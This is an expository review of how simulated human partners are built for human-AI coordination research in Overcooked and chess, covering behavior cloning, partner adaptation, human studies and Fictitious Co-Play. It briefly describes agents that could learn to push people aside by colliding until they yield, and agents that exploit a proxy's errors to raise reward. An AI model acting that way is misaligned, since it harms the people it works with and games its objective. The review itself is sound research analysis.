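# Fixed human proxies and people who learn and adapt during interaction

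## How a fixed human proxy is built and used

A learning agent may need millions of steps of practice, so researchers who want an AI system to work well with people can seldom find enough people to train it with. Instead, they usually train it with a human proxy, a simulated partner that stands in for a person, and they often test it with a second proxy. The usual proxy is a program fitted to recordings of human play, and its rule for choosing actions stays the same throughout the game, whereas people change theirs as they play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give an example from a cooperative cooking game. After picking up a soup, some of their agents always took the same route to the serving counter, right and then down, even when the partner stood in the corner on that route. People who played with these agents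 noticed the habit and kept the corner free, but the proxy was as likely to block the corner late in the game as at the start. An agent trained with the proxy therefore had no chance to discover that partners can learn to make room.

### The kitchen

The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues rebuilt to test coordination. Two cooks move around a small grid. At each timestep, each cook steps in one of four directions, waits, or interacts with the tile in front, for instance to take an onion from a dispenser or set it down on a counter. A soup takes three onions, which cook in a pot for 20 timesteps. One of the players then has to fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving point, for which both players receive 20 points. A test episode usually lasts 400 timesteps, and a score of 200 means ten soups. Both players see the whole kitchen,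 so each is uncertain only about what the other will do.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University, 2026) describes the five standard layouts much as in the table below. The last column gives the number of games between two people that Carroll and colleagues kept for each layout.

| Layout | Kitchen | What the partners have to work out | Games |
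|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space with a single pot | How to avoid blocking each other | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is nearer the onions, the other nearer the serving point | Who does which job | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Which way round to walk | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving on the other | What to pass across and when, since neither cook can finish a soup alone | 12 |
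| Counter Circuit | A larger loop with narrow passages | Whether to hand onions over the counter instead of carrying them round | 15 |

### Scores, self-play and best responses

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to every action in every state of the game. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\sigma$ for the partner's, $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the actions they take at timestep $t$, and $r_t$ for the reward they share. The return of the pair is the total reward they can expect over an episode of $H$ timesteps:

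$$J(\pi,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\Big]$$

Self-play looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes $J(\pi,\pi)$, with copies of the agent in both seats. This has worked extremely well in two-player contests such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help. In a shared kitchen, however, a partner's unexpected move hurts both players. Two copies of one agent can also settle on any convention that works, such as always walking clockwise, and nothing in their training penalizes a convention that nobody else follows. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents trained in self-play with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) scored 287 in Coordination Ring with their own copies, but 41 with partners from other runs of the same algorithm. In Forced Coordination, the score fell from 200 to 10, which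 is equivalent to half a soup.

The alternative is to optimize for a particular partner. The best response to $\sigma$ is the policy with the highest return alongside it:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)=\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\sigma)$$

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, set out why a partner that never changes makes this so convenient. If $\sigma$ depends on the current state and nothing else, the agent can treat the partner as part of the kitchen. Let $T$ be the game's own rule for what happens next. Folding the partner into it gives

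$$T_\sigma(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\sigma(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

and the two-player game has become an ordinary one-player problem that any standard reinforcement-learning method can attack. Much of the fixed proxy's appeal probably lies here. Carroll and colleagues were open about the simplification: they held the human policy constant to keep this property, and they listed people who learn among the things a better model ought to include.

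### From recorded play to a proxy

The partner's policy still has to come from somewhere, and the simplest source is imitation. Behavior cloning treats recorded play as a classification task: given the state, predict which action the person took. With $N$ recorded pairs of state and action, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network to minimize the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma_\theta(b_i\mid s_i)$$

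A step adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave the person's actual move a probability of 0.9, but about 4.6 if it gave that move 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot.

In any single state the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the recordings. That is fine while the recorded players resemble one another. Suppose, though, that half of them always circle the ring clockwise and the other half counterclockwise. At a spot where the state gives no clue, the best-fitting model tosses a fair coin, and it tosses again the next time it comes round, which none of the recorded people did. (Often the state does give a clue, since a cook's position and facing reveal the direction of travel, and cloned models would presumably look much worse if it didn't.)

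Carroll and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of people for about 1,200 timesteps a game. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone, a threshold of 220 points in Cramped Room. The filter is reasonable, but it excluded the weakest pairs from the proxy's training data.

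They then divided each layout's games at random into two groups, split every game into two single-player recordings, and trained a cloned model on each group. One model, BC, was available as a training partner. They held back the other, H_Proxy, to stand in for the real person at test time. Without that separation, an agent could have scored well by exploiting the quirks of its training partner.

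The network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Because data were scarce, the researchers gave it 64 hand-made features instead of the raw state of the kitchen. Some gave the positions, relative to the cook, of the other player; the nearest onion, dish and soup; the dispensers and serving point; and the nearest pot at each stage of filling and cooking. The rest covered the cook's own position and facing and any empty counters next to it. Because these features describe only the present moment, and a network of this kind carries nothing over from one timestep to the next, the proxy could not have picked up an agent's habits even if the recordings had been full of people doing so.

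Cloned models sometimes stalled, for example with both cooks walking into each other indefinitely, so the researchers added a rule by hand that makes a model take a random action after three or more timesteps in the same position. They also trained five versions of each model and picked one BC and one H_Proxy by hand so that H_Proxy scored slightly higher. They reasoned that an imitation usually plays worse than the person it imitates, so the stand-in for the person should be the better player. Paired with themselves, most of the models did about as well as average people in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, and clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

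### The simulations of 2019

Carroll and colleagues compared four kinds of learned agent, each paired with H_Proxy in the human's role. The first was trained with PPO in self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents practised in every pairing and altered copies of the best replaced the worst. The third was the cloned model BC. The fourth, PPO_BC, was designed to play with people and was trained with PPO, with BC as part of the environment, as described above. On most layouts PPO_BC began in self-play and gradually moved to playing with BC, because agents that trained with a competent proxy from the start tended to let it do the cooking. To estimate the highest achievable score, the researchers also trained an agent directly with H_Proxy and called its score the "gold standard". This agent approximates the best response to H_Proxy, which the other agents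 had not trained with.

Agents trained by self-play and population-based training scored very well with partners like themselves, but with H_Proxy they struggled to match even the plain cloned model, which was itself far below the gold standard. PPO_BC beat both groups, which had trained without human data, and came closer to the gold standard. Even the gold standard scored lower than self-play agents paired with each other, because H_Proxy's errors limited what any agent could achieve with it. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, self-play agents did poorly with H_Proxy because they had learned to use only the top pot. They waited for H_Proxy to deliver a soup from that pot while it was filling the bottom one.

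On two layouts, the researchers repeated the comparison with planning algorithms, which search ahead through possible moves instead of learning by trial. A planner with access to H_Proxy's exact policy did well. A planner that assumed BC but was paired with H_Proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the episode and earned little or nothing. The researchers had made every policy deterministic to keep the search manageable, so no random move could break the loop. Although BC and H_Proxy shared a network design, a feature set and a pool of players, the small difference between them was enough to make the plan fail.

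The similarity between BC and H_Proxy also makes PPO_BC's success in simulation less impressive than it first appears. Carroll and colleagues themselves thought BC was very likely closer to H_Proxy than to any real person, and their study with people found the same pattern in a weaker form. They also considered another explanation: BC plays more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may help only because the agent sees more situations, not because BC resembles people. Against this, they noted that population-based training should bring some of the same robustness but had not helped, and that planners, which can handle any state, had also failed. The planners are the better evidence, because the population had only three agents, all with the same network architecture, and so was a weak test of whether training with varied partners helps.

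Yang and colleagues later found the opposite in a harder setting, where agents had to handle layouts absent from the human data and the cloned models lacked specialized hand-made features. Agents trained with plain cloned models did worse with simulated humans than self-play agents did. The gain from a fixed proxy seems to depend on the proxy being a fairly competent player.

Cloned models are often unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Their data cover only the situations that pairs of people got into, so one odd move can lead to a state with few examples, where another odd move is more likely. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), the best cloned models for four newer Overcooked layouts passed 21% of the unit tests of robustness to states, 45% of those of robustness to partners, and 29% of the partner tests that also required memory. In Hanabi, a cooperative card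 game built on hints, cloned agents playing in threes scored zero in 70.92% of games, according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). Further training with regularized reinforcement learning reduced that to 0.27%. Yang and colleagues point out that training an agent against a brittle proxy can make the problem worse, because reinforcement learning trains the agent to steer into states where the proxy's errors increase the agent's reward.

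### The same proxy in 2026

Researchers still use the 2019 proxy. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group at the University of Washington, counts over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. The group's tests with simulated humans use the original recordings, and its cloning code comes from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024). The network still has two layers of 64 units. The group trains one model on about 70% of the games and a second, used only for testing, on the rest. The second model has five games to learn from in four of the layouts and three in Forced Coordination, where it imitates a mix of the people who played those three games in or before 2019.

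In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) clone the same recordings by the same procedure and use the result as a fixed partner. Their best agent earned 150 points with it in Cramped Room and 43.8 in Forced Coordination. They also mention that a cloned partner may favor one dominant action and occasionally stall without random moves, a problem the three-timestep rule was meant to fix. The state-blocking work cited above also tests its agents with proxies trained on the 2019 demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University use a cloned model both as a rival method and as one of six test partners. All four groups also recruited people, which suggests that they don't consider the proxy a full substitute. Testing with a proxy is cheap and repeatable, and a shared procedure makes results somewhat easier to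 compare across papers.

### Four kinds of partner

A fixed proxy can react to the agent. If the agent steps into its path, the state changes, and the proxy's next move may change too. But when the same state comes up again later, the proxy chooses its actions with the same probabilities as before. Giving the partner a hidden variable $z$ helps describe what the proxy lacks. This variable stands for anything that affects the partner's play but isn't visible in the kitchen, such as skill, a preferred direction, tiredness, or an opinion of the agent. Partners then fall into four cases according to how $z$ behaves.

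A *fixed* partner has no such variable, or has one that never differs:

$$b_t\sim\sigma(\cdot\mid s_t)$$

H_Proxy is a fixed partner. It moves randomly after a stall, which requires counting a few timesteps, but that count can be added to the state. A fixed partner can reproduce a typical player's habits and persistent faults, such as taking a clumsy route or preferring the nearer pot, at one level of skill.

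For a *varied* partner, chance picks $z$ at the start of the episode and it then stays put:

$$z\sim p(z),\qquad b_t\sim\sigma(\cdot\mid s_t,z)$$

This captures differences between people, in skill, pace or preferred role, and leaves each person unchanging. Training with a population usually takes this form, and Ahmad and colleagues draw one partner uniformly from a pool for each episode. Memory now becomes useful to the agent. After watching the partner's moves up to timestep $t$, it can weigh the possibilities by

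$$p(z\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t-1},b_{0:t-1})\propto p(z)\prod_{k<t}\sigma(b_k\mid s_k,z)$$

In Coordination Ring, a few steps may show which way the partner tends to walk, and that knowledge stays useful until the episode ends. Ahmad and colleagues also write the kitchen's dynamics as an average over the whole pool of partners at every step. Read literally, that formula describes a partner who is replaced at every timestep, which amounts to a fixed partner with noisy habits. Their training procedure, however, keeps one partner for the whole episode.

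A *drifting* partner changes from within:

$$z_{t+1}\sim D(\cdot\mid z_t),\qquad b_t\sim\sigma(\cdot\mid s_t,z_t)$$

Fatigue, wandering attention and growing ease with the controls through practice all fit this case. The agent's actions do not appear in $D$, so the agent can track the change and work around it but cannot influence it. What the agent learned about the partner early in the episode slowly goes out of date. Real fatigue may fit only roughly, because a person whose partner makes them do all the walking will presumably tire sooner.

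For a *responsive* partner the agent's own behavior enters the update:

$$z_{t+1}\sim U(\cdot\mid z_t,s_t,a_t),\qquad b_t\sim\sigma(\cdot\mid s_t,z_t)$$

This includes learning an agent's habits, coming to trust it or give up on it, and settling into a shared way of working. In the Cramped Room example, $z$ would hold the person's current guess about the agent's route, and each delivery would improve that guess until the person left the corner free. Each of the agent's actions then both moves the soup along and teaches the partner something. The best response to such a partner may give up points early to establish a routine that earns more later. It may also be inconsiderate. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues watched self-play agents repeatedly collide with people until the people gave way, and an agent trained with responsive partners could learn to do this on purpose.

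## How people change while they play with an agent

It is easy to define a partner whose play responds to what the agent has done so far, but harder to measure how much people behave like one, because most studies give a person only a few minutes with each agent. This section starts with the experiment that Carroll and colleagues ran after their simulations, with real people in place of H_Proxy.

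### The 2019 study with people

The researchers recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired each with one of three agents, trained by self-play, by population-based training, or with a cloned model (PPO_BC). Everyone played one game of 400 timesteps in each of the five kitchens, in the same order. PPO_BC scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Scores differed by agent type in an analysis of variance (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, PPO_BC scored higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01).

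These figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person hardly tried to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these people, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to see where it would break. With all the games included, PPO_BC's lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06). The paper also reports p < .01 for the overall test on the full data, but F(2,250) = 4.10 gives a p of about .02. Dropping uncooperative games is reasonable for comparing cooking scores. But obstructing an agent is also a good way to learn how it behaves, so the filter may have removed some of the learning this section is about.

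PPO_BC's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guessed that this was because people can work out how to get an agent to perform well, whereas H_Proxy can't. This would mainly help the self-play agents, whose ways of coordinating are opaque, and do little for PPO_BC, which needs less working out. One of their examples is the people who learned to keep the corner free in Cramped Room. The explanation is plausible but speculative, as the paper acknowledges.

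There are other possible explanations. The researchers pointed out that the cloned model imitated people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so PPO_BC had trained for the wrong partner there. After the study with people, they also improved the training settings and updated the simulations, but they did not repeat the study. The simulations and the study with people therefore used different agents as well as different partners.

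If people adapt to opaque agents, the self-play agents should score well below PPO_BC at first and catch up as the person gets to know them. Each person played each layout only once, so the 2019 data could show this only within a single game, for instance by comparing the first 200 timesteps with the last 200. Scores from successive games can't show it, because a change between games could just as well come from the new layout. A proper test would have each person play many games with the same agent in the same layout.

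### Three reasons for a rising score

Even then, a rising score would be ambiguous. The person may be learning the game: the controls, the recipe, the way round the kitchen. That knowledge is useful with any partner. Or the person may be learning the agent, which helps with this agent and perhaps with similar ones. There are also order effects, such as tiredness late in a session or a habit carried over from the previous agent. A simple additive model helps to keep these apart. Let $n$ be the number of rounds the person has played in total, counting the current one, and $k$ the number played with agent $j$. The expected score is then

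$$S_j(n,k)=\mu_j+g(n)+h_j(k)+c$$

where $\mu_j$ is a baseline for the agent, $g$ covers practice at the game and tiredness, $h_j$ covers familiarity with the agent, and $c$ is whatever carries over from the agent before. Real effects surely don't add up this neatly, but the model does show what a given design can reveal.

In the most common design, people play each round with a new agent, so $k$ is always 1. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* used this design to compare GAMMA, a method that trains agents with partners drawn from a generative model, with several other methods. Eighty people played 60-second rounds, with the agents in random order. Scores rose over the trials, which the paper cites as evidence that people learn and adapt during an evaluation. They evidently do, but the rise can't come from growing familiarity with any one agent, because nobody played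 with one long enough. It probably reflects practice at the game, since 49.5% of the participants described themselves as Overcooked novices and 17.9% as new to video games. Some of it may also come from getting used to AI partners in general.

Randomizing the order spreads the practice effect evenly over the agents, so the comparison is fair, but it covers only first meetings. Other recent studies share this limit. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds, each with a different agent. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 participants played one episode of 200 timesteps with each of six agents. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also used one game per agent, but each game lasted four minutes, or 2,400 timesteps,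 partly to compare how well teams adapt within a game. Minute-by-minute scores from these games could show whether a person and an agent were improving together.

The opposite design gives each person a single agent for many rounds. $n$ and $k$ are then always equal, so the study can measure only the sum of $g$ and $h_j$. Comparing groups with different agents helps somewhat, because if practice adds the same amount in every group, any difference in how fast scores rise must come from the agents. That assumption could fail if one agent does most of the cooking and leaves the person little to practise. To measure the effect of familiarity separately, a study has to make $n$ and $k$ differ, most simply by changing the partner partway through.

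### Twenty games with the same partner

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), people kept the same partner for much longer. The paper introduces software for running multiplayer experiments in a web browser, and it presents its studies as demonstrations of that software, not as definitive psychological experiments. In one study, which used a copy of Cramped Room, 23 people played 20 episodes with a self-play agent whose policy never changed, and 18 pairs of people played 20 episodes together, after exclusions for inactivity.

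Pairs of people improved steadily, while people playing with the agent scored about the same throughout. Even so, the people playing with the agent gradually took over more of the deliveries from it. The agent's policy was fixed, so this shift must have started with the people. A fixed proxy would not have reproduced the shift, which also would not have been visible in the total score.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people probably kept learning, but that their progress didn't show because the agent could do most of the work alone. That may be part of the explanation. But the teams still had room to improve, since two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, substantially more than a person and the agent managed together. Perhaps people soon found a tolerable routine and stopped looking for a better one, or perhaps the agent's habits left them little to gain. The steeper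 curve for pairs of people is also hard to interpret, because two beginners were learning the game as well as how to play with each other, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately.

People don't always learn much in a short session. A companion study used Slime Volleyball, a competitive game in which two players keep a ball in the air. Rally length increased little or not at all over 30 points, whether people faced an agent or each other. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of a fast game with unintuitive physics.

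People's beliefs about their partner may matter too. Participants paired with the Overcooked agent waited in a simulated waiting room, as if the software were looking for another player, and later answered a questionnaire about whether they thought their partner was human. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft over three sessions. In some teams, the third member was an experienced experimenter posing as an AI. Teams without a supposed AI did significantly better from the second session on, although their third member was new to the task. Neither kind of team changed significantly across sessions (p = .08 and p = .06), so the study doesn't clearly show a difference in learning. Because no AI took part, it is mostly evidence about the effect of calling a teammate an AI.

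If the agent adapts as well, it is even harder to tell who is learning. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people play two rounds of five episodes with each of two agents, in a kitchen where the partners had to settle on one of three recipes without talking. The share of episodes that ended in a delivery rose within a round with the NestRL agent and stayed flat with the other agent, PACE, and the difference in slopes was significant (p = .008). Practice at the game is unlikely to explain this difference, because the same people played with both agents. The NestRL agent conditions its actions on a summary of the interaction so far, and the researchers credit the rise to this adaptation, but the delivery rates would look the same if the people had done half the adapting.

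### Evidence that people learn the partner

In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) did not pair people with each other, partly because when both players' strategies are unknown and changing, nobody can tell who is adapting to whom. A partner with known rules removes this difficulty. They used a two-player version of *The Mind*, a cooperative card game in which the players must together lay down all their cards in ascending order. The cards are numbered between 1 and 100, and each player holds one card on the first level and ten on the tenth. Players can't communicate and don't take turns, so the only clue to the partner's hand is how long the partner waits.

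Each of the 150 participants played with one of five programs. The linear program waited in proportion to the gap between its lowest card and the last card played. At half a second per number, it would play a 40 ten seconds after a 20. The Bayesian program treated the person's silence as evidence that they held high cards, and played once the probability that its own card was lower reached 85%. Both programs came in two versions, one with a fixed tempo and one that adjusted its tempo to the speed of recent plays. The fifth program chose at random every second whether to play.

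For the two programs that adjusted their tempo, the researchers separately counted the errors that people and programs made by playing too early. Between the first and last thirds of their cards, people's error rate fell from 18.8% to 12.6% with the linear partner and from 14.6% to 10.7% with the Bayesian one. The programs' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. So the improvement came mainly from the people, even though the later levels, with nine or ten cards in each hand, were probably harder to time.

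Some of this was surely practice at the game. Success rates tended to rise with all five programs, including the random one, which has no timing habits to learn. But people also seem to have learned about their partner. The researchers fitted several models of timing to each person's plays. A constant waiting time usually best described people who played with the random program or the fixed-tempo linear one, while a Bayesian model best described people who played with the other three. Everyone played the same game, so the partner probably caused the difference.

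The study also put the language model GPT-6 Astra in the person's place. Its error rate barely changed with the linear partner (9.5% to 9.4%) but fell from 10.0% to 7.2% with the Bayesian one. The researchers call this limited adaptation. That seems right for the linear partner, but with the Bayesian partner the model's error rate fell by about the same proportion as people's did, from a lower starting point and in far fewer games.

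*Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* (Heidersberger, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives the cleanest separation between learning a task and learning a partner, though it involved no computer partner. Pairs of people tried to guide a metal ring along a bent wire without touching it, each holding one side of the handle. The 44 participants came in groups of four. Everyone trained for 15 trials with one partner, then did 15 more with the same partner and 15 with another member of the group, who had trained just as long with somebody else. The researchers randomized the order of the last two blocks across groups, so that on average people had the same amount of practice in both and only their familiarity with the partner differed. People performed well at once with the familiar partner but had to train again with the new one. The same design would work in a ring-shaped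 kitchen, with two equally capable agents that walk around it in opposite directions.

Changing the agent's habits without warning can also break the link. In the competitive game of *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, the opponents played straightforwardly for three games and switched to deception in the fourth. Nearly everyone lost the decisive round of that game. Players with no expectations would presumably have won sometimes, so these losses suggest that people were relying on what they had learned. Their win rate then recovered to over 50%.

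Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, found that people playing Rock, Paper, Scissors learned to beat computer opponents that followed an exploitable rule, and played close to randomly against opponents that had none. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* found that, in the same game, people's predictions about simple opponents, human or artificial, were best explained by their keeping track of how often each move occurred. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to cooperation, because a rival has reason to break a pattern once the other player has spotted it, whereas a partner in a kitchen usually has reason to keep it.

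### A ranking that depends on the round

Studies that report only an average over rounds can hide these changes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of people working with AI, mostly by taking its advice. The typical study had one session, no practice trials and no feedback on whether answers were right. Ten included conditions with feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

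This invented example shows what an average or a single round could miss. Suppose agent A is fast but rigid, like a self-play agent, and agent B is slower but more accommodating. The scores below are averages over many games.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with a fixed proxy | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B with a fixed proxy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
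| A with a person | 60 | 90 | 120 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 115 |
| B with a person | 100 | 105 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 107.5 |

B scores 40 points higher than A with the proxy, and also in the first round with a person. By the third round A scores higher, and it has the better average over all six rounds. The result therefore depends on the length of the study. B has the higher average after four rounds (106.25 against 102.5), but A has the higher average after five (110 against 107). The proxy in this example predicts both first-round scores exactly, so a researcher who checked it against first meetings would find nothing wrong.

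The table doesn't show what the person learned. To find out, the researcher could replace A in round seven with an equally capable agent that has different habits. If the score dropped from 140 back to 60, the whole gain of 80 points would have come from knowledge of A. If it dropped to 100, half the gain would have come from practice at the game and carried over to the new agent.

None of the experiments with repeated rounds has shown a reversal of this kind. McDonald and Gonzalez tested only one Overcooked agent, and in the study by Biswas and colleagues the agent with the higher overall delivery rate was also the one that improved. A direct test of the 2019 explanation would need a self-play agent and PPO_BC in the same kitchen, with each person playing perhaps 20 games with one of them before switching to an unfamiliar partner.

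## Proxies at several levels of skill

People vary widely in how well they play Overcooked, and about half of the participants in the GAMMA study were novices. An agent trained with a single cloned model practises with a partner at only one skill level, which may not match that of any real person.

### The average player

Suppose the recordings come from players at several levels, and players at level $k$ follow the policy $\sigma_k$. As with the cooks who circle the ring in opposite directions, a cloned model that cannot see the difference blends them:

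$$\hat\sigma(b\mid s)=\sum_k p(k\mid s)\,\sigma_k(b\mid s)$$

Here $p(k\mid s)$ is the share of recorded visits to state $s$ that came from players at level $k$. Suppose a soup is ready, and an expert fetches a dish with probability 0.9 but a novice with probability 0.2. With equal numbers of each in the data, the clone fetches it with probability 0.55. Over five such moments, the expert fetches the dish all five times in 59% of runs and the novice almost never does, so the average for people is about 30%, compared with 5% for the clone. The clone misses all five in 2% of runs, compared with 16% for people. An agent that trains with the clone therefore rarely meets a partner it can leave to handle the dishes, or one who needs it to take over.

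Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured the effect of averaging, though over hurried and unhurried moves. They trained two versions of a model that predicts human moves, one with the players' clock times and one without. They scored each move by how far it fell short of a strong engine's choice, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). People lost an average of 60 centipawns a move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% of their time left. The version without clock times played worse than people who had plenty of time and 14.9 centipawns better than people who were nearly out of it. The version with clock times stayed within a few centipawns of people throughout.

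### Fictitious Co-Play

A cheap way to get partners of different standards is to save copies of an agent while it is still learning. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) on this idea, and the method needs no human recordings. They first trained 32 agents in self-play, separately and from different random starting points, so that different runs could settle on different conventions. From each run they kept three checkpoints: the untrained network, the network when it first earned half its final reward, and the finished network. They then froze all 96 copies and trained one new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each episode. If $\sigma_{i,c}$ is checkpoint $c$ of run $i$, the new agent approximates

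$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{c=1}^{3}J(\pi,\sigma_{i,c})$$

The agent's network has a memory, so its play can depend on what the partner has done so far in the episode. The partners are varied but unchanging.

The researchers tested FCP with three kinds of simulated partner it had not trained with, and then removed parts of the method. The table gives the average number of soups per episode across five kitchens. For the cloned human proxy, they built a new model using the 2019 procedure.

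| Test partner | Full FCP | Finished copies only | Finished copies only, varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the early and middle checkpoints more than halved the score with the human proxy. It also cut the number of training partners from 96 to 32, so the narrower range of skill may not explain the whole drop. Varying the network designs recovered part of the loss with the same 32 partners, which suggests that other kinds of variety also help.

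For the human study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants through Prolific, an online pool of research volunteers. After a tutorial, each person played 20 one-minute episodes with agents and kitchens in random order. After every second episode, they rated their preference between the last two partners on a five-point scale. The study compared FCP with three main alternatives: a self-play agent; an agent from "population play", in which 32 agents train together in random pairs; and an agent trained, like PPO_BC, with a cloned model. It also included a version of FCP without the early and middle checkpoints.

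People paired with FCP delivered more soups on average than people paired with any other agent (p < .001 for each comparison), and did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. The version of FCP without checkpoints did significantly worse (p < .001). The clone-trained agent outscored the self-play agent (p < .001) but did not differ significantly from the population-play agent. People preferred FCP to every other agent (p < .05 for each comparison). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-play agent (p = .003), although teams with either agent delivered similar numbers of soups, so people evidently cared about more than the score.

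The recordings of play give some idea of why FCP did well. It moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, so it probably got stuck behind people less often. It also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one. People stood still much of the time. Self-play and population play seldom expose an agent to a partner who does that, but FCP also trains with untrained networks, which do little useful besides standing still.

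FCP's win over the clone-trained agent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clone was built from very little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the clone on half of that data, or about two and a half games, compared with six or more in 2019. Like most of the studies in the previous section, this study mainly covered first meetings.

### Does a half-trained network play like a novice?

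FCP can succeed even if its early checkpoints don't resemble beginners. The best evidence on whether they do comes from chess. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) took snapshots of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by self-play, from different points in its training. They measured how often each snapshot chose the same move as human players in nine rating bands. Ratings rise with wins and fall with losses, and the average on Lichess, the site that supplied the games, was 1525. They also trained their own models, called Maia, on human games from each band.

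| Model | Best match with human moves | Rating band where it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, early snapshot | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, later snapshot | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, late and very strong snapshot | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

The early snapshot matched weak players better than strong ones, as a proxy for weak players should. But the snapshot in the second row matched about 40% of moves at every level, so it is a better model of an 1100-rated player than the early snapshot, even though it plays far better chess. Limiting how far the conventional engine Stockfish searches ahead did not produce novice-like play either, since all the limited versions matched strong players better than weak ones.

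Human beginners and half-trained networks are likely to be weak in different ways. A beginner knows the rules and can see an obvious capture, whereas a network early in self-play still moves almost at random. In the kitchen, someone who has finished the tutorial knows that soup needs three onions but is mostly slow and clumsy. A half-trained network may handle onions perfectly and ignore dishes. Training with such a network can still teach an agent to finish a soup without help, which is useful when a real novice stands still. The network is much less convincing as a test partner, because an agent could score well with it by using skills that no beginner would require.

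### Models sorted by rating

To build Maia, McIlroy-Young and colleagues divided Lichess games into bands 100 rating points wide, from 1100 to 1900, and kept only games in which both players fell in the same band. They trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. They left out the fastest games and, in testing, the opening moves and any move by a player with under 30 seconds left. Each model was most accurate at predicting the moves of players at or slightly above its own band, and its accuracy fell as players' ratings got further from that level. The 1900 model matched only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players. Even so, the 1100 and 1900 models chose the same move in 65% of positions, so the difference in skill level changed the proxy's move in only about a third of them.

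Separate models also give an erratic picture of skill. The 1300 and 1500 models might play the right move in a position where the 1400 model misses it. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of a random sample of positions, up from 1% for the original models. That is a big improvement, but in nearly three-quarters of positions the model's play still does not improve steadily with rating.

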